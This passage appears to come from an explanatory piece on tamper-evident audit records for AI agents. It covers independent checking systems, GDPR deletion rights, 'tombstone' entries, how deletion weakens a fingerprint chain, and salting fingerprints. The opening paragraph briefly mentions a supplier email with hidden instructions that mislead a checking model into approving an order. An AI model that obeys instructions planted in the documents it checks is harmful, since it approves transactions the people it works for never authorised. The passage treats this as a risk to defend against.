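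The second system should also use a different model from the agent if possible, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. A different model can still be misled by the record, for instance if a supplier's email contains hidden instructions to approve the order. An ordinary program is cheaper and more predictable for checking measurable facts, such as whether the invoice matches the order.

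### Keeping the record and deleting the person

A record that nobody can alter conflicts with data-protection law. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data deleted in many situations, for example when a company no longer needs the data. Exceptions include data that the company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim, such as a dismissed cashier's file while her case is open.

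Sharif's answer is a "tombstone", a note the software leaves when it deletes an entry's content. The note records the time, the type of entry, the reason for the deletion and the original fingerprint. An auditor can see that something is missing and ask why, but she cannot tell from the note whether the stated reason is genuine. A company could therefore use a privacy request as a pretext to remove an awkward entry.

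The tombstone also weakens the chain. Suppose the company deletes the second entry in the Monday example and keeps its fingerprint, 480. The auditor can still confirm that 480 and $2,400 lead to 760. But without the $960 she can no longer calculate 480 from the first entry, so somebody could change the first entry without breaking the rest of the chain. Sharif's format also has a combined fingerprint for the whole session. If the company had stored it outside the company, the auditor could detect the change by recalculating it, but the draft's list of checks for auditors does not include this step.

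Keeping personal data out of the chain from the beginning is safer. The chain then contains only a fingerprint of each document, so the company can delete the document without changing the chain. Sharif's ban on raw inputs and outputs already works this way for most content.

A fingerprint can still reveal short or predictable information. If a document contains only a daily wage, a computer can calculate the fingerprint of every whole amount from $1 to $1,000 in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the software can add a long random number to the document before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number together with the document. Kühlewind and Birkholz also warn that case numbers can let an outsider follow one person's activities across several services, even when the contents are secret.

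Some evidence can survive deletion. The company can remove customers' names from the 64 duplicate receipts and keep the receipt numbers, times and amounts, which are enough to repeat the Monday calculation. If a worker has kept the original file of a warning letter, along with any random number added to it, an auditor can calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the chain, even if the employer has since deleted the letter. A match would show that the letter existed in exactly that form when the company lodged the fingerprint.
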